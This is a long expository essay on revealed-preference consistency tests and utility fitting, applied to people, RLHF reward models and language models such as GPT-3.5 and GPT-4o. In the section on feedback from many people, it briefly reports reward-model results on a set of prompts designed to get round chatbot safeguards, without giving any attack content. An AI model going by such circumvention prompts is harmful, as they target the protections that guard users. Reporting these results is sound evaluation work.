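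For the shopper's two budgets of £5, we can calculate by hand the probability that a random shopper would violate GARP. On Monday a random shopper buys anything from 0 to 5 kilos of rice and spends the rest on lentils. That basket would also have been affordable on Thursday only if it contains less than 1⅔ kilos of rice, which happens one time in three. By symmetry, a random basket from Thursday would have been affordable on Monday one time in three. The choices violate GARP only if each basket would have been affordable on the other day, so the probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The neighbour's budgets of £4 have the same shape, so eight random shoppers in nine would have passed as he did. The average CCEI of a random shopper on two such budgets is 0.98. More choices make random shoppers much easier to detect. Over ten Mondays and ten Thursdays at these prices, about 97 per cent of them would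 violate GARP.

Whether the budget lines cross also matters. If one lies entirely inside another, no pair of choices from the two can violate GARP. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) cites a warning that nested budgets weaken tests on annual household surveys, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

They also think that uniformly random choice is too crude a comparison. If real people choose in a region where the budget lines do not cross, the test is unlikely to detect violations, however often the simulated choices produce them. They propose shuffling the choices that real subjects made instead. In one example with two budgets and two subjects, uniformly random choice produces violations about 12 per cent of the time. Shuffling produces them 25 per cent of the time if the subjects chose near the crossing in the right pattern,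 and never otherwise.

Selten (1991) proposed a measure of predictive success that accounts for the difficulty of the test. It is the share of people who pass minus the share of random choosers who would. Andreoni and colleagues report the violation rates needed to calculate it for two experiments. In one, subjects divided money between themselves and a partner. Only 9 per cent of them violated GARP, against 75 per cent of random choosers, so the predictive success of utility maximisation is 91 − 25 = 66 percentage points. In the other, subjects chose between gambles, and 44 per cent violated GARP, against 91 per cent of random choosers, which gives 56 − 9 = 47 points. Researchers can make the same adjustment for one person by subtracting the average CCEI of random choosers from that person's CCEI. The neighbour, whose CCEI is perfect, then scores 0.02, and the shopper scores −0.18.

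None of this settles how low a score must be before an observer rejects utility maximisation. Many researchers use a threshold of 0.95, which Varian suggested for "sentimental reasons", as Echenique recounts. Cherchye, Demuynck, De Rock and Lanier (2020) proposed that the observer should instead presume that a person chooses at random until the record gives evidence against it. Their test keeps the person's budgets but repeatedly shuffles the shares of spending among them. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled records have a higher CCEI than the real one, the person counts as an approximate utility maximiser.

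The shopper spent 20 per cent of her money on rice on Monday and 80 per cent on Thursday. If we swap these shares, she buys 4 kilos of rice and half a kilo of lentils on Monday, and the reverse on Thursday. That record satisfies GARP, so the test gives no evidence that she was maximising a utility function. The test uses her own spending shares, so it also avoids comparing her with an imaginary shopper who might spend everything on lentils.

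### Consistency scores in people

Many groups of people do well on GARP tests. Andreoni and colleagues describe studies in which nearly all patients in a psychiatric hospital chose consistently when spending tokens at its shop, and even very drunk subjects remained fairly consistent. Seven- and eight-year-olds did worse, but children of eleven or twelve did about as well as university students.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, the best-known study of differences between adults, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) interpret consistency as a sign of good decision-making. According to the 2013 working paper, 1,182 Dutch adults from a representative panel each made 25 choices online. In each choice, they divided points between two accounts at varying exchange rates, knowing that a random draw would decide which account paid out. The average CCEI was 0.881. It was 3.3 percentage points lower for people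 with low incomes than for those with high incomes, and 5.1 points lower for older people than for younger ones.

They then compared the wealth of 517 households with the score of the person who managed each household's finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 per cent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. Other specifications gave between 15 and 19 per cent. The estimate hardly changed when they also adjusted for income in earlier years.

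Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measured an ability that affects decisions in many areas of life. However, the task was a small investment problem, and wealthier people may have had more practice at those. Consistency is also a low standard for good decision-making. A subject who put every point in the same account every time would have a CCEI of 1, despite often choosing the account that bought less for the same chance of winning. When Choi and colleagues added a copy of each choice with the two accounts swapped, this behaviour counted as inconsistent, and the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

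If the score reflects a lasting ability, it should be similar when the same person takes the test again. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) examined this in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, using eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. They measured reliability as the share of score variation due to stable differences between people, and took 0.75 as the minimum for good reliability. In their main experiment, 148 people shared money with their best friend at varying exchange rates, in three formats, and then repeated the tasks. The reliability of the CCEI was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the format. It was 0.51 for the 97 people who returned five months later.

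Consistency scores seem to have been unreliable because most people scored so well that there was little difference between them to measure. A person's score on one occasion predicted their score on another less well than the group average did. Careless mistakes seem a less likely cause, because neither consistency nor reliability improved when Nitsch and colleagues let participants revise some of their choices.

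Splitting the Dutch data in half and comparing each subject's two scores gave a reliability of 0.50 for the CCEI and 0.16 for the Houtman-Maks index. Reliability this low makes the scores a poor basis for judging any one person. It does not refute the association with wealth, since noise in a score usually makes an association look weaker than it is.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who choose consistently in an experiment also do so in ordinary life. They had two years of purchase records from a supermarket chain in southern China, and they persuaded 1,055 of its customers to make 22 investment choices like the Dutch ones. The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 for monthly purchases of meat and vegetables. But the correlation between a person's two scores was close to zero on every index. In a second experiment, scores on different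 tasks did correlate, at between 0.25 and 0.41. In the supermarket data, scores for different foods or different years correlated only weakly.

Although the averages are similar, they are much stronger evidence of utility maximisation in the experiment than in the supermarket. Cherchye and co-authors' test classified 77 per cent of people as approximate utility maximisers based on their choices in the experiment, but only 23 per cent based on their choices in the supermarket. People who qualified in the experiment were no more likely than the rest to qualify in the supermarket.

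Some of the supermarket violations may not be mistakes. Chen and colleagues found signs that preferences between meat and vegetables differ between spring and autumn, and between discounted and full-price purchases. A customer who prefers more vegetables in spring can violate GARP over a year while buying what they want every month. The researchers also partly constructed the budgets by adding up a month of shopping trips and averaging the prices.

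These results are evidence against a single general ability to choose consistently, and so against the broadest reading of the Dutch study. In the Chinese sample, neither income nor education predicted the experimental CCEI. But frequent shoppers were more consistent in the supermarket, which suggests that people choose more consistently when they are familiar with the kind of choice.

### Consistency scores in language models

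*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to apply these tests to a language model. It used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. The goods were risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each of these four versions of the 25 tasks 100 times, for 10,000 choices in all, and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

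GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the people. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four versions. But Chen and colleagues found that the score dropped significantly when they stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets stayed the same. It also dropped when the model had to choose from a list of 11 options. Maximizing a utility function over the goods would not explain either drop, so the original score depended partly on a convenient presentation.

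Newer results are mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect results for transitivity, continuity and monotonicity (preferring more to less). But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made its choices much less consistent with GARP. Andrews also cites 2026 work by Tak and co-authors, who found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, though fewer when models reasoned for longer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of choice. A CCEI for a language model therefore describes one version of the model in one set-up.

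Even a perfect score may reflect a simple rule. The neighbour spent £2 on rice and £2 on lentils on both days. Anyone who always divides their money equally between two goods will satisfy GARP at any prices, because this maximises the quantity of one multiplied by the quantity of the other. A model that had learned to split every budget in half would get a CCEI of 1 without comparing any baskets. People use such shortcuts too. In the second experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues in 2025, about a quarter of the participants chose options near the middle whenever the two prices were similar.

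Andrews, an economist, proposes to use the index in training as well as in testing. A developer would generate artificial budgets, record the model's choices, and penalise the model by 1 − CCEI. Nobody would have to label the right answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the choices are with each other. The test could also be much harder than the one GPT-3.5 passed, with more goods and many more budgets than human subjects would tolerate. If prices are drawn at random from a continuous range, the violations that leave the CCEI at 1 have a probability of zero, because they require exact ties.

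The penalty would not favour any particular utility function, and Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom while pursuing terrible goals. The developer also has to decide which choices should be consistent with each other. Andrews suggests giving the model one role at a time and testing for consistency only within that role, since it is unclear whether a model should make the same choices as a cautious pensioner and as a young investor. If the developer pooled the choices from both roles, a model that played each role well might violate GARP as a result.

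## What a fitted utility function says when none truly fits

Researchers can measure how far a record of choices is from fitting any utility function, but many never do. They assume the choices are noisy and have a computer find the utility function that fits best. This procedure returns a utility function even when none fits the choices well.

### Fitting with noise

If an observer assumes that an agent always takes the best option, one contradictory choice is enough to reject a utility function. A model with noise never rejects one outright. The standard model for choices between two options is the Bradley-Terry model:

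P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))]

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with beta absorbed into the utilities. As before, the probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities and is never zero or one. Every possible record of choices therefore has a nonzero probability under every utility function.

Maximum likelihood picks whichever of these functions makes the recorded choices most probable. Suppose an agent picks A over B in 70 trials out of 100. If the model gives this choice a probability of p, the probability of the whole record is proportional to p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰, which is highest when p is 0.7. The best-fitting gap between the utilities of A and B is therefore the logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. If the agent had picked A every time, no gap would be best, because a larger one would always fit better. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan,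 Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) handles this case by adding a small penalty for large utilities.

Suppose the agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in 70 trials out of 100. Fitting each pair separately gives a utility gap of 0.85. But the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, so no utility function can produce all three.

When the observer raises u(A) slightly, the log-likelihood changes at a rate equal to A's actual wins minus its expected wins under the model. At the best-fitting utilities, these two numbers must be equal for every option. A won 70 times against B and 30 times against C, or 100 times out of 200, and B and C also won 100 times out of 200 each. Only equal utilities give every option 100 expected wins, so the fitted utilities are the same as for an agent who tossed a coin for every choice.

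Offered A and C, the coin-tosser takes C half the time and the cyclic agent takes it 70 per cent of the time, but the fitted function predicts 50 per cent for both. An observer who looks only at the fitted utilities would not see that the function fits the cyclic agent badly. The observer could discover this by also comparing the predictions with the recorded choices, because a model with a separate probability for each pair makes the cyclic agent's 300 choices about 50 billion times more probable than equal utilities do.

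An observer who assumes that choices are noisy can also overestimate the noise. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, points out that for any candidate utility function, some set of errors will reconcile it with the data. Banzhaf therefore looks for the function that needs the smallest errors, without assuming how they are distributed. Banzhaf tested this method on a survey in which people chose between plans to repair acid rain damage in the southern Appalachians. About 97 per cent of the choices needed no error at all, and the average error was worth about $0.75, compared with about $75 in a more conventional model related to Bradley-Terry. Because the method assumes less, its answer was less precise. It valued a set of improvements at between $44 and $210 for the average household, while the conventional model gave a single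 figure of $49.

### The choice of questions

When no utility function fits, the best-fitting one depends on which questions the observer asked. This is easiest to see with weighted least squares, the method in Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. Let Y(i, j) be the strength of the agent's preference for i over j, which is negative if the agent prefers j. The observer looks for the scores s that minimise

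Σ w(i, j) × [s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j)]²

The sum runs over the pairs that the agent compared, and the weight w(i, j) is the number of comparisons for that pair.

Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a strength of 1. If the observer asks about each pair equally often, the best scores are all equal. Now suppose the observer asks about C and A only a tenth as often as about the other pairs. By symmetry, the gap between A and B is the same as the gap between B and C. If x is the size of that gap, the observer has to minimise

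2(x − 1)² + 0.1(2x + 1)²

The minimum is at x = 0.75. The observer now reports that the agent ranks A over B over C, with gaps of 0.75, though the agent has not changed. Neglecting the A–B pair instead would have put B first, and neglecting the B–C pair would have put C first. The other three rankings appear if the observer asks about one pair more often than the other two. An observer can therefore get any of the six rankings from this agent.

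The Bradley-Terry model has the same weakness. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70 per cent of the time, and an observer records 1,000 choices between A and B, 1,000 between B and C, and only 100 between C and A. The best fit ranks A over B over C, with a utility gap of about 0.63 between adjacent options. It predicts that the agent will pick A over C 78 per cent of the time, but the agent does so only 30 per cent of the time.

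If a utility function truly fits, the weights given to the comparisons don't matter. An agent who prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 1, and A to C by 2 has scores that match every comparison exactly, so those scores fit best under any weighting. An observer can therefore test the model by changing the weights and refitting. If the ranking changes by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong. The test is useful because real data are rarely balanced. Jiang and colleagues note that a few blockbusters on Netflix receive an overwhelming number of ratings, while most films receive few.

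### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Jiang and colleagues showed that, for given weights, any set of pairwise preferences splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a part that consists only of cycles. Least squares finds the scores, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 2, and A to C by 1. These preferences are transitive, but their strengths do not add up, since the first two imply that the agent prefers A to C by 4. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, while consistent scores would give zero. With equal weights, the cyclic part splits this 3 evenly, with 1 on each step.

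| | Recorded preference | Part from scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The sums of squares for the two parts add up to the total, so the scores account for two-thirds of the record and the cycles for one-third. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. It also distinguishes the two agents who looked the same under the Bradley-Terry model. The 70 per cent cycle falls entirely in the cyclic part, while a coin-tosser's choices show only chance variation in both parts.

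The certificate also depends on how often the observer asks each question. For the agent with three preferences of strength 1, the scores account for none of the weighted total when the weights are equal, but 64 per cent of it when the weight on the C–A pair is 0.1. A fit can therefore look good merely because the observer rarely asked about a pair that the scores fit badly.

With more options, the method also shows where the inconsistencies are. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The cycles are then local, and the ranking is reliable between the two groups but not within them. Other cycles pass through many options even though every set of three that the agents fully compared is consistent, which can happen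 only if some comparisons are missing.

The calculation takes little compute, whereas nobody knows a fast general method for finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. But the calculation does not identify the cause of the cycles, which may be errors or may come from a person judging the options by several criteria.

### Mixtures of consistent rankings

Inconsistent choices can also come from an agent who is consistent at every moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give the example of Jim, a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Jim begins to doubt her rationality, but she explains that she teaches in a different building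 on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place.

On any given day she has a strict ranking of the three places, and an observer who knew the day could predict all her choices. But a Bradley-Terry fit would give the places equal utilities, as if she did not mind where they met.

To see which choice rates a mixture of rankings can produce, consider the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any strict ranking makes at most two of them true. The average number of true statements across a mixture of rankings is therefore also at most two:

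P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle inequality. For a cycle in which all three probabilities equal p, it requires 3p ≤ 2, so p can be at most two-thirds. Jim's adviser is at the limit. The agent who follows the cycle 70 per cent of the time is over it, because the three probabilities add to 2.1. If that agent has a definite preference for each pair on every occasion, all three statements must be true at once on at least a tenth of occasions. But an observer would need about 180 choices for each pair before a measured rate of 70 per cent was significantly above two-thirds by the usual 5 per cent standard.

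Choices that look sensible can violate the same inequality. Another student's adviser picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. The majority choices rank A first, B second and C third. But the probability of C over A is 30 per cent, so the sum is 2.1 again, and no mixture of rankings could produce these choices. With up to five options, a mixture exists whenever every set of three satisfies the inequality, but with six or more, the choices must also meet further conditions.

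Passing the test is weak evidence that an agent has rankings at all. An agent who chooses by tossing a coin passes easily. So does an agent who follows the cycle in one direction on half of all days and in the opposite direction on the others, because it picks each option in a pair half the time, even though its choices are inconsistent every day.

The distinction matters for the best-known evidence that people have cyclic preferences. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported an experiment with five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Tversky expected some people to ignore such a small difference in probability and take the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the probabilities were further apart, which would produce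 a cycle. Eight students, selected from 18 volunteers, chose between every pair 20 times. Tversky took the gamble a student chose more often in each pair as the one the student preferred, and concluded that some of the students had intransitive preferences.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that majorities can form a cycle even if the person, like Jim's adviser, has a consistent ranking on every occasion. The students also could not say they were indifferent, and indifference easily produces cycles by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice among five gambles would have at least one majority cycle 88 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. Regenwetter and colleagues add that Iverson and Falmagne had already corrected Tversky's statistics in 1985 and found only one significant violation among the students.

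They then applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies, and concluded that violations were no more common than would be expected from false alarms. Of 107 data sets that pooled different people's choices, 12 violated the inequality, only four of them significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues put little weight on the pooled results, partly because some of those studies let people change earlier answers. Pooled choices also reveal little about any one person.

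Whether Tversky's data show cyclic preferences is not fully settled. A Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, although Regenwetter and colleagues point out that it did not consider mixtures of rankings. Ranyard and Taylor write in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky but later work cast doubt on the evidence. *Risky decision making* (2016) also reports that recent attempts did not reproduce the pattern. Tversky's data are therefore poor evidence that people hold cyclic preferences. They are also poor evidence that each person has a single utility function, because the mixture that explains the data without cycles contains several.

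### Feedback from many people

Chatbot developers often fit one utility function to the choices of many people. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each response. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. They usually fit the reward model by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what a reward model learns when the comparisons it is trained on depend on hidden context, which is information the model does not receive as input, such as who made each comparison. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the reward model learns to give such information a low score, although the few students who need it would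 benefit greatly.

They proved that the fitted utilities rank the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison with another option. The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each option's expected total of wins equals its actual total. An option with a higher utility has more expected wins under the model, so it must also have more actual wins. The penalty for large utilities does not change the order. The 70 per cent cycle is a special case in which all the Borda counts are equal.

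The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any option any utility. For real reward models, the data are finite, the pairs depend on what the developers collect, and a neural network usually cannot change the score of one response without affecting others.

Even under ideal conditions, the reward model may not rank the response with the highest average value first. Suppose 60 per cent of users value response X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent of users, including everyone who likes X, value response Y at 3, and the others value it at 1. Everyone values response Z at 2. The average values are 6 for X, 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z. X wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, while Y beats Z 90 per cent of the time. Adding up each response's win rates gives 1.2 for X, 1.3 for Y and 0.5 for Z. The reward model therefore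 ranks Y first, although a majority prefers X to each alternative.

The reward model would have ranked X first if nobody had seen Z, or if users had compared Y with Z less than half as often as they compared the other pairs. The developers could therefore change the chatbot's behaviour by changing which pairs of responses they show people, without anyone's preferences changing.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking does match average values if the hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every option. But no method can recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone in every case. Suppose half of all users gain 3 from having response A instead of response B, and half lose 1. In a second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3. Both populations split evenly between the responses, so their comparisons are identical, but A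 is better on average for the first population and B is better for the second.

They propose fitting a distribution of utilities for each response, so that a wide spread can reveal disagreement in the data that an ordinary fit hides. They tested this on a public dataset in which people had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of a set of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. When they instead scored each response by the low end of its distribution, the figure fell to 13 per cent in the better of two versions. Accuracy on the helpfulness judgements fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

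Pooled feedback can also form a cycle even when each person is consistent. If equal numbers of people rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, a cycle like the one among the adviser's meeting places. A model can represent a cycle if it gives each option more than one number. For example, it could place the options around a circle and make the preference between two of them depend on the sine of the angle between them. With A, B and C evenly spaced, this model can reproduce the 70 per cent cycle exactly. But it has no highest-scoring response for the chatbot to aim at, so the developers need another target. They could have the chatbot pick among the three responses at random, a policy that no single response beats more than half the time.

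### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices of language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

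They fitted a Thurstonian model, which works like Bradley-Terry but gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Like Bradley-Terry, this model cannot represent a majority cycle, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Fitting it also produces utilities for any set of choices, so the important evidence comes from checking how well they fit. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers.

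Mazeika and colleagues used a program that more often chose pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities or that the model had rarely compared. This could have shaped the ranking for an agent with many cycles, but with so few cycles it probably made little difference. If anything, comparing outcomes with similar utilities should make cycles more common.

A model that answers "A" whichever outcome comes first is harder to interpret. Averaging the two orders counts this as a 50 per cent preference, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that the model is expressing indifference. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. These results are good evidence that models answer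 this way mainly when their preferences are weak.

"Utility Engineering" concludes that value systems have emerged in language models, and some of the values look alarming. To compare human lives in different countries, the paper fits U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell repeated the comparison of countries with different answer options. When GPT-4o had to choose from a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale included "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias came largely from the forced choice.

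The two results are compatible. GPT-4o may have a slight lean that appears only when it has to pick a side. The neutral answer could also be a result of how it was trained to talk about human lives, so it does not rule out the lean. But the neutral answer is evidence against using the fitted utilities to predict what the model would do when it can decline to choose. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure directly.

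That figure also depends on how the model's choices change with the number of people saved. If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is the exponential of the gap in b divided by a. With a gap of 1, a slope of 1 gives about 2.7 lives for one, while a slope of 0.2 gives nearly 150. A model whose choices depend little on how many people an option saves will therefore seem to value the two countries' lives very differently, even if its preference between the countries is mild.

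Mazeika and colleagues did test other changes in presentation. GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, or relabelled the options. Khan and colleagues tested five models on questions from opinion surveys and found that reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of text often moved responses by more than the typical difference between countries. The studies used different questions and measured stability differently, so both results can hold. A model can keep roughly the same ranking of 500 varied outcomes while its answers to finely graded survey questions shift.

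A newer study, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026), tested 20 open-weight models on gambles that should make cycles more likely. It used three of Tversky's sets of gambles and two similar ones, each in six formats. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, which removes the sampling error that complicates human experiments. Each model had 30 chances to pass, and failed one if its choices among any three gambles in the set were inconsistent. On the test of majority choices, the models passed between 9 and 30 times each. About 5.5 per cent of all groups of three gambles formed a cycle, and two-thirds of those cycles ran in the direction Tversky had predicted for people.

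These models did better on the test for a mixture of rankings, and better still at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more random, much like lowering beta. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement at higher temperatures to arithmetic, since raising the temperature pushes every probability towards 50 per cent. In the 70 per cent cycle, for example, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds of each choice, which lowers 70 per cent to 60. The cycle then passes the triangle inequality, although the preferences still run in a circle.

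The higher rate of cycles is compatible with the results of Mazeika and colleagues, because Tversky designed these gambles to be hard to rank and the largest models in the newer study had only 70 billion parameters. The two studies differ more on the effect of context. Mazeika and colleagues found that placing long software-engineering tasks before the questions barely changed the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version. Song and colleagues showed 12 of their models their own last ten choices, and the models' average number of passes on the majority test fell from about 23 to 11 out of 30. For those models, utilities fitted to isolated questions would be a poor guide to a series of related decisions.

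## What can be learned from nearly random choices

Choices can be nearly random because a language model runs at a high temperature, or because a person is tired or bored. Very different utility functions fit such choices almost equally well, and telling these functions apart may take more choices than the agent will ever make.

### How quickly the evidence shrinks

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent's utility for A is higher than its utility for B by Δ. The Boltzmann formula then reduces to

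P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

β and the utility gap Δ appear only as a product, so even unlimited choices between A and B identify only βΔ. With more options, an observer who assumes that β is the same for every choice can also compare gaps. If the product is 0.2 for A and B and 0.1 for B and C, the first gap is twice the second, whatever β is.

When βΔ is small, the probability p of picking A is close to 1/2 + βΔ/4, so halving β halves the agent's lean towards A. The standard error of the observed share of A choices hardly changes, and is about 1/(2√n) for n choices. The lean reaches two standard errors when n is about 16/(βΔ)², so halving β quadruples the number of choices needed. Statisticians express this through Fisher information, which measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. One choice carries β²p(1 − p) of information about Δ, which is close to β²/4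 when choices are nearly random.

| βΔ | How often the agent picks the better option | Choices needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 67 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 160,000 |

Even a record of that length has about an even chance of falling short of two standard errors. An observer who wants to succeed 98 times in 100 needs roughly four times as many choices.

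An observer who knows beta can divide the measured product by it to get Δ, but dividing by a small beta also magnifies the chance variation. Suppose Δ is 1 and beta is 0.1. After 100 choices, the estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 2, and in more than a quarter of such records it would be negative, as if the agent preferred B.

At a beta of zero, every utility function gives each option in a two-way choice a probability of one half, so the choices provide no evidence for one function over another. A Bayesian observer can still report a preference, but it comes entirely from the prior. For example, an observer might start with an 80 per cent probability that the agent prefers A by 1 and a 20 per cent probability that it prefers B by 1. Seeing the agent pick A once raises the first probability to 92 per cent if beta is 1, but only to about 82 per cent if beta is 0.1. If beta is zero,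 it is still 80 per cent after a million choices.

Most real options differ in several ways at once. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, studied a chooser who weighs d features and answers randomly generated yes-or-no questions. They fixed the overall size of the weights, so that beta alone sets how noisy the answers are, and asked how many answers an observer needs to estimate the weights to within an error of ε. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number is d/(β²ε²) when beta is below about 1. An observer therefore needs about a hundred times as many answers at a beta of 0.1 as at a beta of 1. For larger betas the number falls more slowly, as d/(βε²), and beyond a beta of about 1/ε it stays near d/ε. (Noise is not always a nuisance, since someone who never errs between two options reveals only their order.)

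### Indifference, carelessness and uneven noise

Three employees repeatedly fill in forms to choose between two pension funds, and the office's records show each of them picking each fund half the time. The first doesn't care which fund she gets, so her Δ is zero. The second cares a great deal but never reads the forms, so his beta is zero. The third reads every form carefully, but a faulty scanner replaces her answers with random ones. An observer couldn't work out which employee is which from these records, however many forms the employees filled in.

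The observer could replace one of the funds with another that charges ruinous fees. The woman who was indifferent would now reliably avoid it, while the other two records would stay at 50 per cent. If the scanner garbled only one answer in five, the careful reader's recorded rate of avoiding the fund would rise to 90 per cent but no higher, however bad the fund was, whereas Boltzmann errors become rarer as the gap in utility between the funds grows. This test works only because the observer already knows that nobody wants ruinous fees, and it assumes that people read the new form as carefully as the old ones.

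That assumption often fails, because people take more care over some subjects than others. Suppose many thousands of customers buy both lunch and home insurance through the same app. When one dish is worth £1 more to them than another, they pick it 73 per cent of the time, so their beta for lunch is 1 per pound. Flood cover is worth £100 a year to each, but they only skim the insurance page. When two policies differ only in flood cover, they pick the one that includes it 52.5 per cent of the time. The product of beta and the £100 difference in value is therefore 0.1, so their beta for insurance is 0.001 per pound.

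An observer who assumes that customers have a beta of 1 for everything will conclude that flood cover is worth 10p to them. A shopping assistant built on this estimate would drop the cover to save 50p. Data from more customers would only make the estimate of 10p more precise.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with the same problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. In their example, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the person doesn't care about the laptop, or perhaps they do care but had too much else to think about. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own beta:

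P(path) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path) )

Here φᵢ is the amount of feature i along the path, θᵢ is its weight in the person's reward function, and βᵢ is how much care the person takes over it. When βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

One method first looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, using simulations of demonstrators who attend to a feature or ignore it to set what counts as wide. Wide variation could mean that the demonstrator doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. The learning algorithm then gives that feature a high beta in the new demonstrations and a low beta in the old ones. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this generally recovered the reward function faster than asking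 about random features.

A study with 12 people and a real robot arm gave more limited support. Naming the neglected feature improved the paths chosen using the learned reward function by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking for more demonstrations without guidance made them worse by 0.018. Much of this difference came from the betas rather than the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to the demonstrations from every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

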